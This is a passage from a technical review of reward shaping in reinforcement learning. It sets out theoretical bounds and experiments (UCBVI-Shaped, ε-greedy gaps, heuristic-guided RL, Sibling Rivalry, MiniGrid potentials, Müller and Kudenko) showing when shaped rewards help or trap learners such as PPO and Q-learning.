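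Laud and DeJong wrote a simple algorithm that plans n steps ahead, where n is the reward horizon. In each new state it tries every n-step plan repeatedly, takes the first action of the plan with the best average, and moves on. With |A| actions and up to b possible outcomes for each, there are at most bⁿ⁻¹|A|ⁿ plans. The maze has three actions with one outcome each, so there are 3 plans per cell with the correct potential, 2,187 with the potential that ignores the wall, and 6,561 without shaping. The bound on learning time is therefore exponential in the reward horizon. It does not depend on the total number of states, because the algorithm can ignore states that a good policy never visits.

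This upper bound is for an algorithm that learns nothing about one plan from trying another. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the true dependence is often milder. On an open grid with four directions of movement, only 2n² + 2n + 1 cells lie within n steps. For n = 8, there are 145 cells but 65,536 sequences of moves, so an algorithm that kept statistics for each cell could learn in polynomial time.

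Laud also studies potentials that are correct at a few subgoals and have the same low value everywhere else, so the space between subgoals is a plateau. If good behaviour nearly always reaches a subgoal after n steps, the reward horizon is n. The amount of exploration needed to cross a plateau then depends on its width, and doubling the width squares the number of plans in a task like the maze.

Laud and DeJong also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, with about 30 actions per episode. They delayed the shaping reward, giving its average after every 1, 5 or 15 actions. The walker first averaged 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively, and after 7,000 without shaping. Increasing the delay from 1 action to 15 therefore roughly tripled the learning time, far less than exponential growth would.

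Littman and colleagues (2022) later used the analysis to recommend that designers choose rewards that widen the gap between the best action and the others, and that shorten a measure of the horizon.

### What an optimistic learner can skip

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how much of the state space an agent can ignore if it has a rough guess at the values. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by optimism. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and adds to each value estimate a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N tries. A rarely tried action therefore looks good until the agent has tried it enough to learn otherwise.

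Their modified version, UCBVI-Shaped, also takes in a function Ṽ, which is a guess at the best achievable value V* of each state. The guess can be wrong, but it has to satisfy

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s,

for some number β ≥ 1. This makes βṼ(s) a ceiling on the true value. The algorithm uses Ṽ in two ways. *Bonus scaling* makes the exploration bonus for an action roughly proportional to Ṽ in the states it leads to, so the agent spends less effort on places with little to offer. *Value clipping* cuts any estimate above βṼ(s) down to βṼ(s).

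Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The goal on the left makes the start worth 0.9, and a smaller reward on the right is worth 0.3. If Ṽ is exactly right and β is 1.5, the ceiling on the value of going right is 0.45. After a few tries, the bonus for going right has shrunk enough that left looks better, so the agent stops going right and can leave the rest of that side unexplored, however long it is. The *effective state space* is every state except those the agent can reach only through actions ruled out this way.

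Gupta and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total return the agent loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. Up to a logarithm, the leading term is proportional to

H β Ṽ_max √(S_eff |A| T),

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ and S_eff is the number of states in the effective state space. Ruling out the other states adds a term that grows only logarithmically with T.

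A flat Ṽ does not rule out any part of the state space. If Ṽ = c everywhere, the condition requires βc to be at least the highest value anywhere. The ceiling on every action is then at least as high as the value of the best one, so S_eff is the whole state space. A flat Ṽ can still tighten the bound by lowering the ceiling. If an agent can earn at most 1 per episode, a flat ceiling of 1 replaces the default ceiling of H. With episodes of 100 steps, that makes the leading term a hundred times smaller than in the standard bound.

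When Ṽ is badly wrong in one region, the effect depends on the direction of the error. Suppose Ṽ is 1 on the right side of the corridor instead of 0.3. The condition still holds, so the agent explores the right side as thoroughly as it would have without Ṽ, finds the lesser prize, and turns left. The extra exploration is limited to the states on that side.

An underestimate is much worse. Suppose Ṽ is correct except at one doorway on the left, where it is a tenth of the true value. Since β is a single number for the whole task, it must be at least 10. The ceiling on the right then rises to 3, which rules out nothing, and the leading term grows tenfold. If the designer keeps β at 1, the guarantee no longer applies. Clipping holds the doorway's estimate at about 0.09, below the 0.3 on the right, regardless of experience, so the agent may never learn to go through the doorway.

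In simulated mazes, Gupta and colleagues made Ṽ by multiplying V* by random factors. Shaping helped a lot in a double corridor with many irrelevant states, but only a little in a single corridor, which has few states to skip. A poor Ṽ along the only route slowed learning considerably, but in an open grid this happened only when Ṽ was very poor.

UCBVI-Shaped differs from ordinary reward shaping because it never gives the agent Ṽ as a reward. It counts every visit, plans with a learned model of the task, and enforces the ceiling itself. PPO with a shaped reward does none of these things. The bound therefore shows how much a potential could help a learner designed to exploit it, and PPO may benefit much less from the same potential.

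### Shaping and the exploration gap

In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) analysed *ε-greedy* agents, which are closer to common practice. These agents pick a random action with probability ε and otherwise act greedily.

Dann and colleagues' *myopic exploration gap* measures how easily an agent that explores myopically can discover that its current policy is not the best. For any better policy, let D be its advantage in return over the current policy, and let c be the largest factor by which it visits any state-action pair more often than the exploring agent does. The gap is essentially the largest value of D/√c over all better policies. The upper bound on the number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows as 1/gap², and Dann and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound.

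They illustrate this with a grid task in which the agent has 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. If the only reward is at the goal, many poor policies have a gap of ½(ε/|A|)^(13/2). With four actions and ε = 0.1, 1/gap² is about 3 × 10²¹. In another version, the agent gets a small one-time bonus for each breadcrumb on the way to the goal. If the breadcrumbs are three steps apart, 1/gap² falls to at most about 4 × 10⁷, because the agent only has to find the next breadcrumb by chance, not the whole route. But if the breadcrumbs lead into the wrong corner, 1/gap² is again about 3 × 10²¹ for an agent that has learned to collect them all.

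Breadcrumbs are progress bonuses, so they change how policies compare, whereas potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. When the learner stores its values in a table, the gap depends on the reward only through differences between returns. Dann and colleagues conclude that potential-based shaping leaves the gap unchanged, however good the potential.

This may seem surprising, since such shaping often helps in practice, but the paper's appendix explains it with an example. An agent walks down a binary tree with H levels, turning left or right at each fork, and only one leaf has a reward. The shaped version gives +1 for the correct first turn and −1 for the first wrong turn after that. Every policy has the same return as before, and an agent that only maximised its next reward would walk straight to the rewarded leaf.

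If all values start at 0, the correct first turn soon has a value of +1. Each wrong turn after it drops to −1, below the untried alternative, so the agent eliminates wrong turns one at a time and finishes in about H/ε episodes. If all values start at −1, a wrong turn earns −1, which matches the agent's existing estimate, so the agent learns nothing from it. The agent then has to choose all the remaining turns correctly by chance in one episode, which takes about 2^(H−2) episodes. For a tree with H = 20 levels and ε = 0.1, starting at 0 takes roughly 200 episodes and starting at −1 takes roughly 262,144. The shaping helped only because zero was an optimistic starting value for the shaped reward. The same effect decided whether the greedy agent escaped from s2.

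This mostly fits the claim that shaping improves exploration. The shaped tree has a reward horizon of 1, and Laud and DeJong's algorithm would solve it quickly from any starting values, because it tries both turns equally often at every fork. UCBVI-Shaped is optimistic by design. Both algorithms have their own method of exploring, and a good potential reduces how much exploration they need. An ε-greedy agent explores only through occasional random actions, and the potential does not make those more likely to succeed.

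The two views do conflict on the stronger claim that potential-based shaping makes random exploration itself more efficient. Dann and colleagues rule this out for tabular learners. Their proof does not extend to neural networks, where the gap also depends on which value functions the network can represent. The walker experiment cannot settle the question either, because Laud and DeJong changed only the delay of the shaping reward, not the starting values.

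### Shortening the horizon at the price of bias

Potential-based shaping keeps the original discount factor, so even with a perfect potential the learner still tries to work out the distant future for itself. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, lower the discount factor as well. Their method needs a guess at the value of each state, which they call a heuristic and which can be the same function as Φ. The agent then trains with

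reward r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) and discount factor λγ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on Φ for everything after that. λ rises towards 1 during training, so the heuristic guides the early stages and then fades out.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall splits exactly into two parts. One is regret, from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and the other is bias, from solving the shortened task instead of the real one. A lower λ makes the regret easier to reduce but can increase the bias. If Φ is within e of the best achievable value in every state, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

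e(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the agent looks about 9 steps ahead instead of 100, and the bias can be as large as 119e. At λ = 0, the upper limit on the bias rises to 10,000e.

In the maze, if Φ is the potential that ignores the wall, this bias can trap the agent at s2. When λ is below about 0.75, the optimal policy for the shortened task is to keep bumping into the wall at s2 forever. More exploration would not help, because the agent has already found that optimal policy. PPO with an untrained critic had the same threshold, but that problem disappears as the critic improves, while this one remains until λ rises.

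Under this theory, it is safer for a heuristic to be too low than too high, as long as it stays high along the best route. If Φ is too high somewhere, the agent is rewarded for arriving there and, with a short horizon, may never learn that nothing good follows. The reverse holds in UCBVI-Shaped, where an overestimate causes some extra exploration and an underestimate can keep the agent from finding the goal. Which error does more damage therefore depends on whether the learner tests its high estimates or accepts them.

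Cheng and colleagues also tried the method with SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard robot-control algorithm. On a simulated reaching task with sparse reward, SAC did poorly both without shaping and with potential-based shaping. With the shortened horizon, it reached the best performance much faster. Across their robot-control tasks, potential-based shaping did even worse than the original reward. They suggest this happened because shaping changed the scale of the values, to which SAC is very sensitive, and left the horizon as long as before, but the comparison does not separate these two effects.

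### When random play is a good guide

A useful heuristic does not have to come from a good policy. Cheng and colleagues show this with a chain of ten cells in which the best policy always moves right. They took one heuristic from the values of a short-sighted policy and another from the values of a policy that moves at random. The random policy has the lower return from the starting cell, but its values follow the same trend as the best policy's. With λ = 0.5, only the random policy's values led the agent to the best policy.

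*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw et al., 2023) compiled complete tables of 155 popular benchmark tasks, which made it possible to calculate every value exactly. In surprisingly many of these tasks, an agent acts optimally if it always takes the action that would be worth most if all later actions were random. The proportion is higher still among the tasks that PPO solves within five million steps. The paper's *effective horizon* extends the idea to harder tasks. It is roughly the number of steps an agent has to plan ahead before random play gives a good enough estimate of the value of the remaining steps.

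The maze has this property even without shaping. A random walker that starts nearer the goal tends to arrive sooner, so the random policy's values rise along the whole route, including from s2 to s3. Potential-based shaping does not change how these values rank actions, so the dip after s2 does not mislead a learner that has measured them accurately. But these values can be hard to measure. The arm almost never inserts the peg when it moves at random, for example, so it would need a huge number of attempts to detect the correct ranking.

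### Small targets in many dimensions

The chance of random success can fall very quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each state is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the potential is flat except within 0.1 of a goal that is well away from the cube's faces. The table gives the share of the cube that lies within 0.1 of the goal, and the average number of random points needed to hit that region.

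| Dimensions | Share of the cube | Random points needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.031 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 239 |
| 7 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.9 billion |

The share shrinks because a point near the goal has to be close in every coordinate at once. The seven-dimensional case corresponds to the seven joints of the arm in the peg task. Doubling the peak's radius makes the region four times larger in two dimensions and 1,024 times larger in ten, so widening the peak helps most in high dimensions. If the potential slopes towards the goal from everywhere, the agent doesn't need to search for this region, because it can improve one coordinate at a time.

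Real tasks are often easier than these figures suggest. To touch a peg, an arm only needs its gripper at the right three coordinates, and many combinations of joint angles will put it there. Similarly, for tasks that a limited number of features can describe, Gupta and colleagues cite regret bounds that grow with the number of features instead of the number of states. Demonstrations and logged attempts also help by showing where the small region is. For four of their tasks, Cheng and colleagues fitted the heuristic to data from partly trained policies, so the learner did not have to find the good states blindly.

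A task is harder when it requires a precise sequence of contacts. If the arm had to hit a three-dimensional target of the size in the table by chance at each of the peg task's five stages, the probability of completing all five would be about 1.3 × 10⁻¹², lower than for the single target in ten dimensions. A near miss can also undo the earlier stages.

### An exponentially flat region

An agent can also receive rewards fairly regularly and still get almost no direction from them. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified language model in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on problems whose final answers a program can check. In their task, the model starts from one of d possible states and must apply L given operations in order, earning 1 if the final state is correct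 and 0 otherwise.

The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The operations form a finite non-abelian simple group with d elements, one for each state, so their order matters. The result holds as d grows towards infinity.
- For any fixed number of operations, applying them in the wrong order or repeating some almost never produces the correct final state.
- The maximum length L_max grows as a power of d between 0.1 and 1.
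- The model is a transformer with a single layer. One part of it stays fixed and can already perform any single operation almost perfectly.
- Training changes only the attention, which selects the operation to apply next. At the start, attention is spread evenly over all L operations.

If L is more than twice a constant set by the fixed part of the model, and the attention scores stay below 0.01, the model is correct about once in d attempts, which is no better than guessing. Every component of the policy gradient is at most about d^(−Ω(L))/L_max, where Ω(L) grows at least in proportion to L.

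The model still earns a reward once in d attempts, but a lucky guess contains almost no information about the correct operation at each step. Doubling L leaves the success rate at 1/d and roughly squares the factor d^(−Ω(L)).

The task has no potential, so this flat region is in the return landscape. "Flat" here describes the exact gradient, averaged over all possible attempts. The measured gradient can also be zero because every attempt in a batch happens to get the same reward, but that is a different problem.

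Huang and colleagues prove that supervised training on the intermediate states escapes the flat region, because it gives feedback after every step. Training on a mixture of problem lengths also escapes it, without changing the reward. If each length is at most a constant multiple of the one before, progress on shorter problems starts to help with longer ones before the model has fully learned the shorter ones. If the gaps are much larger, the model learns one length, scores near zero on the next for a long time, and then learns it abruptly. The mixture with smaller gaps shortens these plateaus by a factor that grows as a power of d.

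## Experiments in mazes and grids with only the reward changed

Bounds and worked examples show that a shaped reward can trap a learner, but not how often it traps PPO and other commonly used algorithms. To find out, researchers train the same learner on the same task many times and change only the reward. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the reward caused the difference. Unless the researchers also vary the learner, the experiment can't show whether the same reward would trap a different one. Most of these experiments also use small mazes and one or two algorithms, so the size of an effect may not carry over to larger tasks.

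### Distance rewards that keep PPO from the goal

In *Keeping Your Distance*, an early demonstration by Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), agents have to reach a goal. An attempt that succeeds earns 1, and one that fails earns −d, where d is the distance from the agent's final position to the goal. The best policy for this reward still reaches the goal.

In Trott and colleagues' simplest task, the agent moves along a warped circular track, so the straight-line distance to the goal has a local optimum partway round. The agent takes five steps, and its reward depends only on where it ends. During training, its final positions gathered at the local optimum and stayed there. When they added a bonus for ending far from that spot, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal.

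Trott and colleagues then used a 10-by-10 maze in which exactly one route joins any two squares. The agent sees its own coordinates and those of the goal, but not the walls, and has 50 steps per episode. In five runs, PPO with the distance reward never reached the goal and instead settled in a corridor along the top of the maze. A short credit horizon is an unlikely cause, because they used no discounting and set λ to 0.98, which makes the horizon about as long as the episode.

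Removing the distance reward did not solve the maze either. Hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal, succeeded in one run out of five, and a curiosity bonus for surprising states did no better. The maze is hard to explore with any of these rewards, so the result shows that the distance reward failed to help, not that it made exploration harder.

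In another of their tasks, the agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid without walls and switches pixels on or off until they match a target pattern. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. The agent never has to increase this distance to succeed, since some pixel always needs switching until the pattern is complete, but PPO still made no progress. Early in training the agent switches pixels more or less at random, and most of those switches are wrong, so PPO soon learns not to switch any. If the pattern had 20 of the 169 pixels on, for example, the first random switch would increase the distance 88% of the time.

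The return landscape has a local optimum here, even though the potential has none. A policy that never switches a pixel scores better than one that occasionally switches a random pixel, so small changes to the first policy lower the return. The same thing happened when the agent had to build a structure in Minecraft, and it stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes.

The choice of learner mattered in the pixel task. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that always takes some random actions, gradually learned the task from the same distance when the reward came after every step, but never learned it when Trott and colleagues gave the reward at the end of the episode.

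### Pairs of attempts that avoid each other

The bonus on the circular track required someone to know where the local optimum was. Trott and colleagues' general remedy, which they call Sibling Rivalry, estimates this from the agent's own behaviour:

1. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, the same starting state and the same goal.
2. Each failed attempt gets the reward min(0, −d + e), where d is the distance from its final state to the goal and e is the distance between the final states of the two attempts.
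3. PPO always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer attempt only if that one reached the goal, or if the two ended within a chosen distance ε of each other.

Suppose both attempts end at the same dead end, 3 units from the goal. Then e is 0 and each earns −3. Now suppose one still ends there, but the other ends 5 units from the goal and 4 units from the dead end. The closer one earns min(0, −3 + 4) = 0, and the farther one earns −5 + 4 = −1. Both score better than when they ended together, so a policy that always stops at the dead end is no longer stable. Once both attempts reach the goal, each earns 1, as with the original task reward.

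With this change, PPO solved the maze in all five runs and also learned the pixel and Minecraft tasks. The distance therefore contained enough information to solve the maze. PPO had failed because it reinforced whichever attempts ended closest to the goal, until nearly all its attempts ended in the same place and there were no better ones to learn from.

The remedy changes both the reward and which attempts the agent learns from, and Trott and colleagues tested how much the choice of attempts matters. In the maze, when ε was so large that PPO learned from most of the closer attempts, the agent went back to the top corridor despite the new reward. When ε was very small, the agent's attempts spread out, but it made slow progress towards the goal. In the pixel task, learning from both attempts every time worked best, so the new reward was enough there.

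Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in U-shaped mazes with increasingly long arms, where nearly every point on the route is farther from the goal than the dead end. It still worked, but the range of suitable values for ε shrank as the distance to the goal became more misleading.

These experiments provide limited evidence about potential-based shaping because, in most of them, the reward came at the end of the episode and an attempt that stopped at the dead end earned more than one that wandered off and failed. Under potential-based shaping with a potential of zero wherever an episode ends, every failed attempt from the same start would have the same discounted shaping total. The dead end would therefore have no lasting advantage, although individual steps towards it could still attract the agent. Testing whether straight-line distance is a poor guide in that case too required comparing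 distances using the exact formula.

### Exact potential-based shaping in two small grids

Khabibullaev and Dandekar made this comparison by training PPO 160 times on two tasks from MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds, with 10 random seeds for each condition. Before the main experiments, they publicly registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests so that they could not pick the most favourable comparison afterwards.

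Both tasks use a 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in one corner and has 324 steps to reach the opposite one. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening crosses the grid. In LavaCrossing, lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The opening moves from one episode to the next. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around it and has no memory of earlier observations.

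Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared four main rewards. One was the task reward alone. Two added potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. One of these measured distance in a straight line, and the other along the shortest path around walls and lava. The fourth was a progress bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance. They scored each run by its average success rate over all of training, from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean score and, in brackets, how many of the 10 runs never learned the task.

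| Reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Progress bonus | 0.00 (10) | not run | 0.00 (10) | not run |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one, by 0.39 with the larger view (95% interval 0.18 to 0.60, p = 0.014) and by 0.34 with the smaller view (0.15 to 0.54, p = 0.010). It also beat the task reward alone, by 0.27 with the larger view (0.09 to 0.48, p = 0.0499) and by 0.35 with the smaller view (0.18 to 0.54, p = 0.007). All p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons, and the 0.0499 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

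The straight-line potential made no detectable difference compared with the task reward alone. With the larger view, the estimated difference was −0.12 (interval −0.39 to 0.16), which is consistent with considerable harm or a modest benefit. With the smaller view, it was 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.26).

The agents' mistakes help explain the gap. Without shaping, PPO soon learned to avoid the lava, and after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. In 88% of those, the agent had not crossed the line of lava, so it mainly struggled to find the opening. At the end of training with the larger view, the agent ran out of time without crossing in 23% of episodes with the straight-line potential and 6% with the shortest-path potential, which leads through the opening when the straight line often runs into lava.

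This may overstate the importance of the potential's shape, because the shortest-path potential also contains information about where the opening is, which the agent often can't see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test giving the critic the same information without shaping, so they can't tell how much of the benefit comes from avoiding false peaks and how much from knowing the map.

### More deaths with shaping, and no learning with a bonus

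Agents shaped with potentials all died more often early in training than unshaped agents. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%, in the same order.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted this from the rule that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. With the straight-line potential, a step into lava halfway to the goal gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best ordinary step there gives about 0.12. The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths than the shortest-path one because it also draws agents to the edge of the lava.

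They tried to discourage this by lowering the potential by about 0.12 in cells next to lava. The change made no detectable difference to learning (0.02, p = 1.0), and the early death rate was 56.3%. This is because, under the formula, an agent loses 0.12 when it enters a cell beside the lava, but if it then steps into the lava, the shaping reward for that fatal step is 0.12 higher than before. The penalty also applies to agents heading for the opening, since the cells around it are next to lava too.

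The progress bonus had the opposite effect on deaths. Only 7.7% of its early episodes ended in lava, the lowest rate of any reward. Even so, none of the 20 runs learned the task. When the agents took the policy's most probable action at every step, they went round in loops in practically every test episode.

The bonus and one of the potentials used the same straight-line distance, tasks and PPO settings, so only the form of the reward differed. The bonus lowered the score by 0.90 on SimpleCrossing (0.86 to 0.94, p < 0.001) and by 0.45 on LavaCrossing (0.24 to 0.65, p = 0.019). An agent that looped until time ran out collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, before discounting, but only 2.05 to 2.50 with the potential-based version. This is the clearest result in the study, and it agrees with the theory.

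### A correct potential that sometimes failed

It is much harder to explain why, on SimpleCrossing with the 5-by-5 view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. Their agents looped until the time limit in almost every training episode. The other seven runs reached final success rates of 94% to 100%. All ten runs without shaping learned the task, as did all ten with the straight-line potential.

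The shortest-path potential has no false peak or plateau on this task. From every cell, some move leads to a higher potential, and following these moves leads to the goal. A local optimum of the potential therefore can't have caused the loops.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected that the runs failed because of the small reward that a negative potential gives for standing still, which adds up over a long episode. The total rewards were consistent with this. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 before discounting, while those that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. To test the explanation, they trained ten more agents with 1 added to the potential everywhere except where an episode ends. This change gave a small penalty for standing still and made running out of time earn less than reaching the goal.

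Adding the constant did not remove the loops. Two of the ten new runs never learned, and the average tendency to loop was about the same as before (0.47 against 0.41, with an interval for the difference from −0.27 to 0.37). Both sets of runs used the same ten random seeds. One seed failed both times, two failed only without the constant, and one failed only with it. The constant also reduced the reward for the final step into the goal, and learning started more slowly. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs still had a success rate below 5%, compared with three before.

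So the reward for standing still is not enough to explain the failures, and their cause is unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two explanations that they did not test. The critic may be unable to learn the values of the shaped task from such a small view. Or the failures may come from their software, which rescales rewards during training and so changes the strength of the shaping.

The PPO settings included no bonus for keeping the policy random, which could have made a loop harder to leave once the agent had learned it. But the unshaped agents used the same settings and none of them failed, so the missing bonus can be at most part of the explanation.

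The three failures could also be partly bad luck. If three of the twenty runs with and without shaping were going to fail whatever the reward was, all three would fall in the shaped group about one time in ten. The planned comparison with the task reward is similarly uncertain. The difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.57 to −0.02, but the corrected p-value was 0.22. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also chose the follow-up experiment after seeing the failures, and they treat its result only as a hint.

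The evidence of harm on this task is stronger for the straight-line potential, which lowered the average score by 0.12 (0.07 to 0.16, p = 0.002), even though every run eventually learned. PPO scored 0.94 without shaping, so shaping could hardly improve the score but could still slow learning.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered a test of whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less, based on how many steps successful agents took from the opening to the goal. They found no detectable difference between the two views for either potential on either task. However, the intervals were wide, and the goal was only 6 to 14 steps from the opening.

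The study used only one PPO configuration and two small grids, so a different rate of random exploration or a policy with memory might change which runs fail. It does show that, under the exact formula, path distance around an obstacle can be a better potential than straight-line distance, at least when finding the way through is the main difficulty. It also shows that PPO can fail even when the potential points the right way everywhere.

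### A perfect potential with the wrong starting values

Tabular Q-learning allows a cleaner test of this last kind of failure because a researcher can set every starting value exactly. Müller and Kudenko used a 25-by-25 grid in which the agent must travel from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. They used V*, the best achievable value of each cell, as the potential, which is the most accurate guidance a potential can give.

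With all action values starting at 0, the agent learned quickly, although it took a while to settle. With all of them starting at −1 or at 1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. The best starting value was slightly negative. (The paper prints it as 0.01, but its argument requires −0.01.)

Starting at −1 fails because it creates the same trap as in the nine-cell maze with a perfect potential. Starting at 1 encourages exploration but fails because learning can take a very long time. With the discount factor of 0.95 and learning rate of 0.1 that Müller and Kudenko used in their other grid experiments, trying a correct action for the first time lowers its value by only 0.005. The grid has 2,500 such values, and the agent has to lower many of them repeatedly before the correct actions stand out.

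With −0.01, a correct action has a shaped reward of 0, which raises its value slightly, while taking a wrong action lowers that action's value. The agent therefore only has to find the correct action in a cell once to prefer it from then on.

In a second set of grid experiments, Müller and Kudenko used a potential based on the number of steps to the goal. They tested their correction, which adds a constant to the potential to account for mismatched starting values, with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting values. With the wrong constant, its performance did not improve in that time.

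When every step gave a reward of −1, again only the matching constant helped, but less reliably, with some runs learning very quickly and others not at all. The unsuccessful runs were the ones that kept returning to a cell where the time limit had ended an earlier episode. With starting values of 0 and a discount factor of 0.95, the correction adds 20 to the reward for the last step of an episode that ends this way. Some runs with the wrong constant began to improve late in training, because negative step rewards encourage exploration.

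Müller and Kudenko next tried the constant with DQN on two standard control tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. A neural network has no single starting value, and its estimates for unvisited states can change during training, so Müller and Kudenko tested a range of constants instead of calculating an exact match.

In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for each step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The potential was higher when the pole was more upright. Agents learned faster with this potential, or with a constant added to it, than with no shaping. When a constant was subtracted instead, the agents failed to learn and their scores stayed near zero.

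In Mountain Car, the agent drives a weak car out of a valley and gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the top. The potential was the car's speed. The agents learned reliably only when the potential was left unchanged or lowered by a constant 100, and lowering it gave the best results.

The way episodes end probably explains much of this contrast. Lowering the potential by 100 adds 100 to the shaping reward for the step that ends an episode. In Cart Pole, an episode normally ends early because the agent has failed, so the change rewards dropping the pole. In Mountain Car, an episode ends before the time limit only if the agent reaches the top. The discounted totals still rank the policies correctly in both tasks, but a new learner receives the large final reward long before it can estimate those totals. The time limit could have caused trouble in Mountain Car as it did in the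 grid, but Müller and Kudenko saw no sign of this.

Mountain Car also shows that a dip in the potential doesn't always stop exploration. The car can't drive straight up the hill and has to roll back and forth to build up speed. Its speed falls to zero each time it changes direction, so the potential dips at every turn, but DQN learned to get past all of these dips.

### How far apart the rewards are

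If dips are passable in some tasks, their width may determine whether a learner crosses them. An experiment in *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) comes close to testing this. The agent pushes a ball through a maze by accelerating it, with 1,000 steps per episode. They compared three rewards: one for reaching the goal, one that rises as the straight-line distance to the goal falls, and one based on the shortest path. They trained agents with PPO and with TD3, a robot-control algorithm that learns from stored past experience.

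Veviurko and colleagues divided the maze into cells and gave a higher reward to cells nearer the goal. They varied the spacing k between rewarded cells. With k = 1 every cell had a reward, and with k = 4 only every fourth cell along the path did. The agent received this path reward for being in a cell, not for moving closer to the goal, so this was not potential-based shaping.

The straight-line reward had local optima, especially in a maze with a fixed goal, and its success depended heavily on the layout. The path reward worked better overall, but PPO and TD3 tended to converge to a poor policy when k was larger. The agents quickly learned to stay in one of the rewarded cells.

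Such a cell can be attractive under the reward that Veviurko and colleagues chose for PPO after tuning. With k = 3, an agent that stays three cells from the goal loses about 0.19 per step. It would lose 1 per step in either of the two cells between there and the goal, and nothing at the goal. Leaving is therefore worthwhile over a long episode, but the agent has to cross two worse cells first. A larger k means more of these cells, so k in effect sets the exit distance.

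Veviurko and colleagues also changed the learner. Their versions of PPO and TD3 maximise the highest single reward in an episode instead of the sum of all rewards, and keep track of the highest reward so far. An agent that has already visited a rewarded cell gains nothing by staying there, so leaving can't lower its score. These versions worked at every spacing tested.

A chain of five states shows the same effect more simply. The agent gets a reward x below 1 for entering or staying in the middle state, and a reward of 1 for entering or staying in the last state. All other moves earn nothing. Veviurko and colleagues updated the values of all the actions in turn, but randomly skipped updates for the last state to imitate an agent that rarely gets there. When they skipped many of these updates, learning from the sum of rewards took much longer than learning from the maximum.

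Suppose x is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. An agent that stays in the middle forever collects a discounted total of 50. The last state is worth twice as much, but each update adds at most 1 to its estimated value, so it takes about 70 updates before moving on looks better than staying. A learner that uses the maximum needs only one visit, since 1 is more than 0.5 even after discounting. The agent gets trapped in this chain because it can collect a mediocre reward repeatedly and seldom sees the better one.

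### Detours that need a longer view

A maze can also be difficult because the agent has to lose progress for a long time before gaining it back. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, found that PPO solved all the standard mazes in a widely used robotics library when trained for long enough, so they built a harder, G-shaped one. The agent starts close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall, and the reward for each step is the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal.

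Over ten seeds, ordinary PPO's success rate stayed at zero, while Henaff and colleagues' method reached about 70%. Its controller picks one of five skills and decides how long to run it, up to 128 steps. One skill learns from the task reward, and the other four learn to move the agent left, right, up or down.

Neither part of the method was enough alone. PPO stayed at zero when it received the movement rewards directly, and so did a version with a controller and skills but no separate rewards for the skills. The successful runs used the same task reward, so changing the learner and giving it practice at useful movements was enough to escape the trap.

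Poor exploration may not be the only reason ordinary PPO failed, however. Henaff and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the detour first takes the agent 3 units farther away and then, 100 steps later, brings it 4 units closer. The discounted total is roughly −3 + 4 × 0.37, or about −1.5, whereas standing still earns 0, so even an agent that explored perfectly would stay where it was. A controller that adds up the rewards over many steps before its next decision discounts them less heavily. Potential-based shaping with a separate reward for the goal would avoid the problem.

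### Potentials from predictions and plans

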